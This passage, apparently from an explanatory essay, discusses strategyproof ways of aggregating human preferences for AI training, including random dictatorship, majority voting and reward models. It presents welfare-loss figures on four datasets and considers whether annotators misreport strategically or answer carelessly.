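### Following one person at random

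Wojtowicz and colleagues set aside the problem of estimating preferences by assuming that each person directly reports weights on known features. They judge a system by how it chooses between pairs of responses, and measure a person's welfare as the gain over tossing a coin for each pair. Their main example of a strategyproof rule is random dictatorship, which draws one person at random for each question and answers as that person would. A report matters only when the rule draws the person who made it, and an honest report then gets that person their preferred answer. A single model that varies its answers can give each person the same expected welfare as this rule, exactly or as closely as the developer likes, so the developer doesn't have to keep a separate model for each person.

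A majority vote on each pair is also strategyproof under these assumptions. This is consistent with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem because each vote has only two options.

The researchers estimated how much is lost by using random dictatorship on four sets of human choices. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides, so a margin of 0.60 corresponds to an 80–20 split.

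| Dataset | Subject of the choices | Majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Which patient should get a kidney | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | Chatbot responses | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| 412 Food Rescue | Who should receive donated food | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | Trolley problems | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The losses are a share of the best achievable gain over a coin toss. They are calculated from utilities fitted to each person's choices, and the fitting assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy.

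In the worst case, the loss has no limit. In the grant example, always including the information gains 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 over a coin toss. Random dictatorship includes it 20% of the time, so it does worse than the coin toss by (0.5 − 0.2) × 1.2 = 0.36.

The paper also proves that a standard reward model is strategyproof if annotators choose without noise and the pairs in training match those in use. This is consistent with the colour example because the two use different measures of success. The fitted model matches average win rates, so if it chooses from each pair using its predicted probabilities, it picks each colour as often as the annotators did. A blue supporter who falsely chooses green over red adds a win for green, removes one from red and leaves blue's total unchanged, so the model picks a colour they like less more often. The lie helps when reinforcement learning pushes the language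 model towards the highest-scoring response, because success then depends on which response ranks first.

If annotators choose noisily, they can gain by exaggerating, even by the paper's measure. Someone who would honestly pick a 75% of the time does better by picking it every time. It is hard to call this lying, since the person does prefer a. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that correcting one's own noise is difficult to separate from manipulation. But it removes information about how strongly people prefer an option. In the earlier case, a third of people choose b over a 90% of the time and the rest do so 30% of the time. If everybody always picks their favourite, the pooled share for b falls from 50% to 33%, although b has the slightly higher average utility.

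### Strategy or carelessness?

These papers work out what a self-interested annotator would do, but they don't measure whether annotators do it. Park and colleagues suggest that people who use online rating systems may give extreme scores to pull the average their way, and Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that annotators might promote narratives they favour, but neither paper presents data on this. In public elections, supporters of a hopeless candidate sometimes vote tactically for a stronger one, and they can learn from polls and parties which candidates are in contention. A paid annotator comparing two summaries has no such guide and probably little interest in the outcome. The risk of misreporting seems greater if a company invites the public to decide how a model should discuss abortion, because campaign groups would have a motive and the means to coordinate answers.

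Carelessness is easier to observe than strategic misreporting. In the kidney data, 23% of the comparisons repeated a question the person had already seen, and people answered 6.9% of these differently. Carelessness also has milder effects. If a tenth of all answers are random, every win probability moves a tenth of the way towards 50%, so red keeps nine tenths of its lead over blue. Strategic answers all push in the same direction and can reverse the order.

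A developer could test for strategic answers by telling a random half of the annotators that their choices between red and green will apply only where blue is unavailable. Blue supporters in that half would have no reason to lie, so if they chose red more often than blue supporters in the other half, that would be evidence that some in the other half were answering strategically. Repeating a question instead wouldn't expose a strategic annotator, who can give the same false answer twice.
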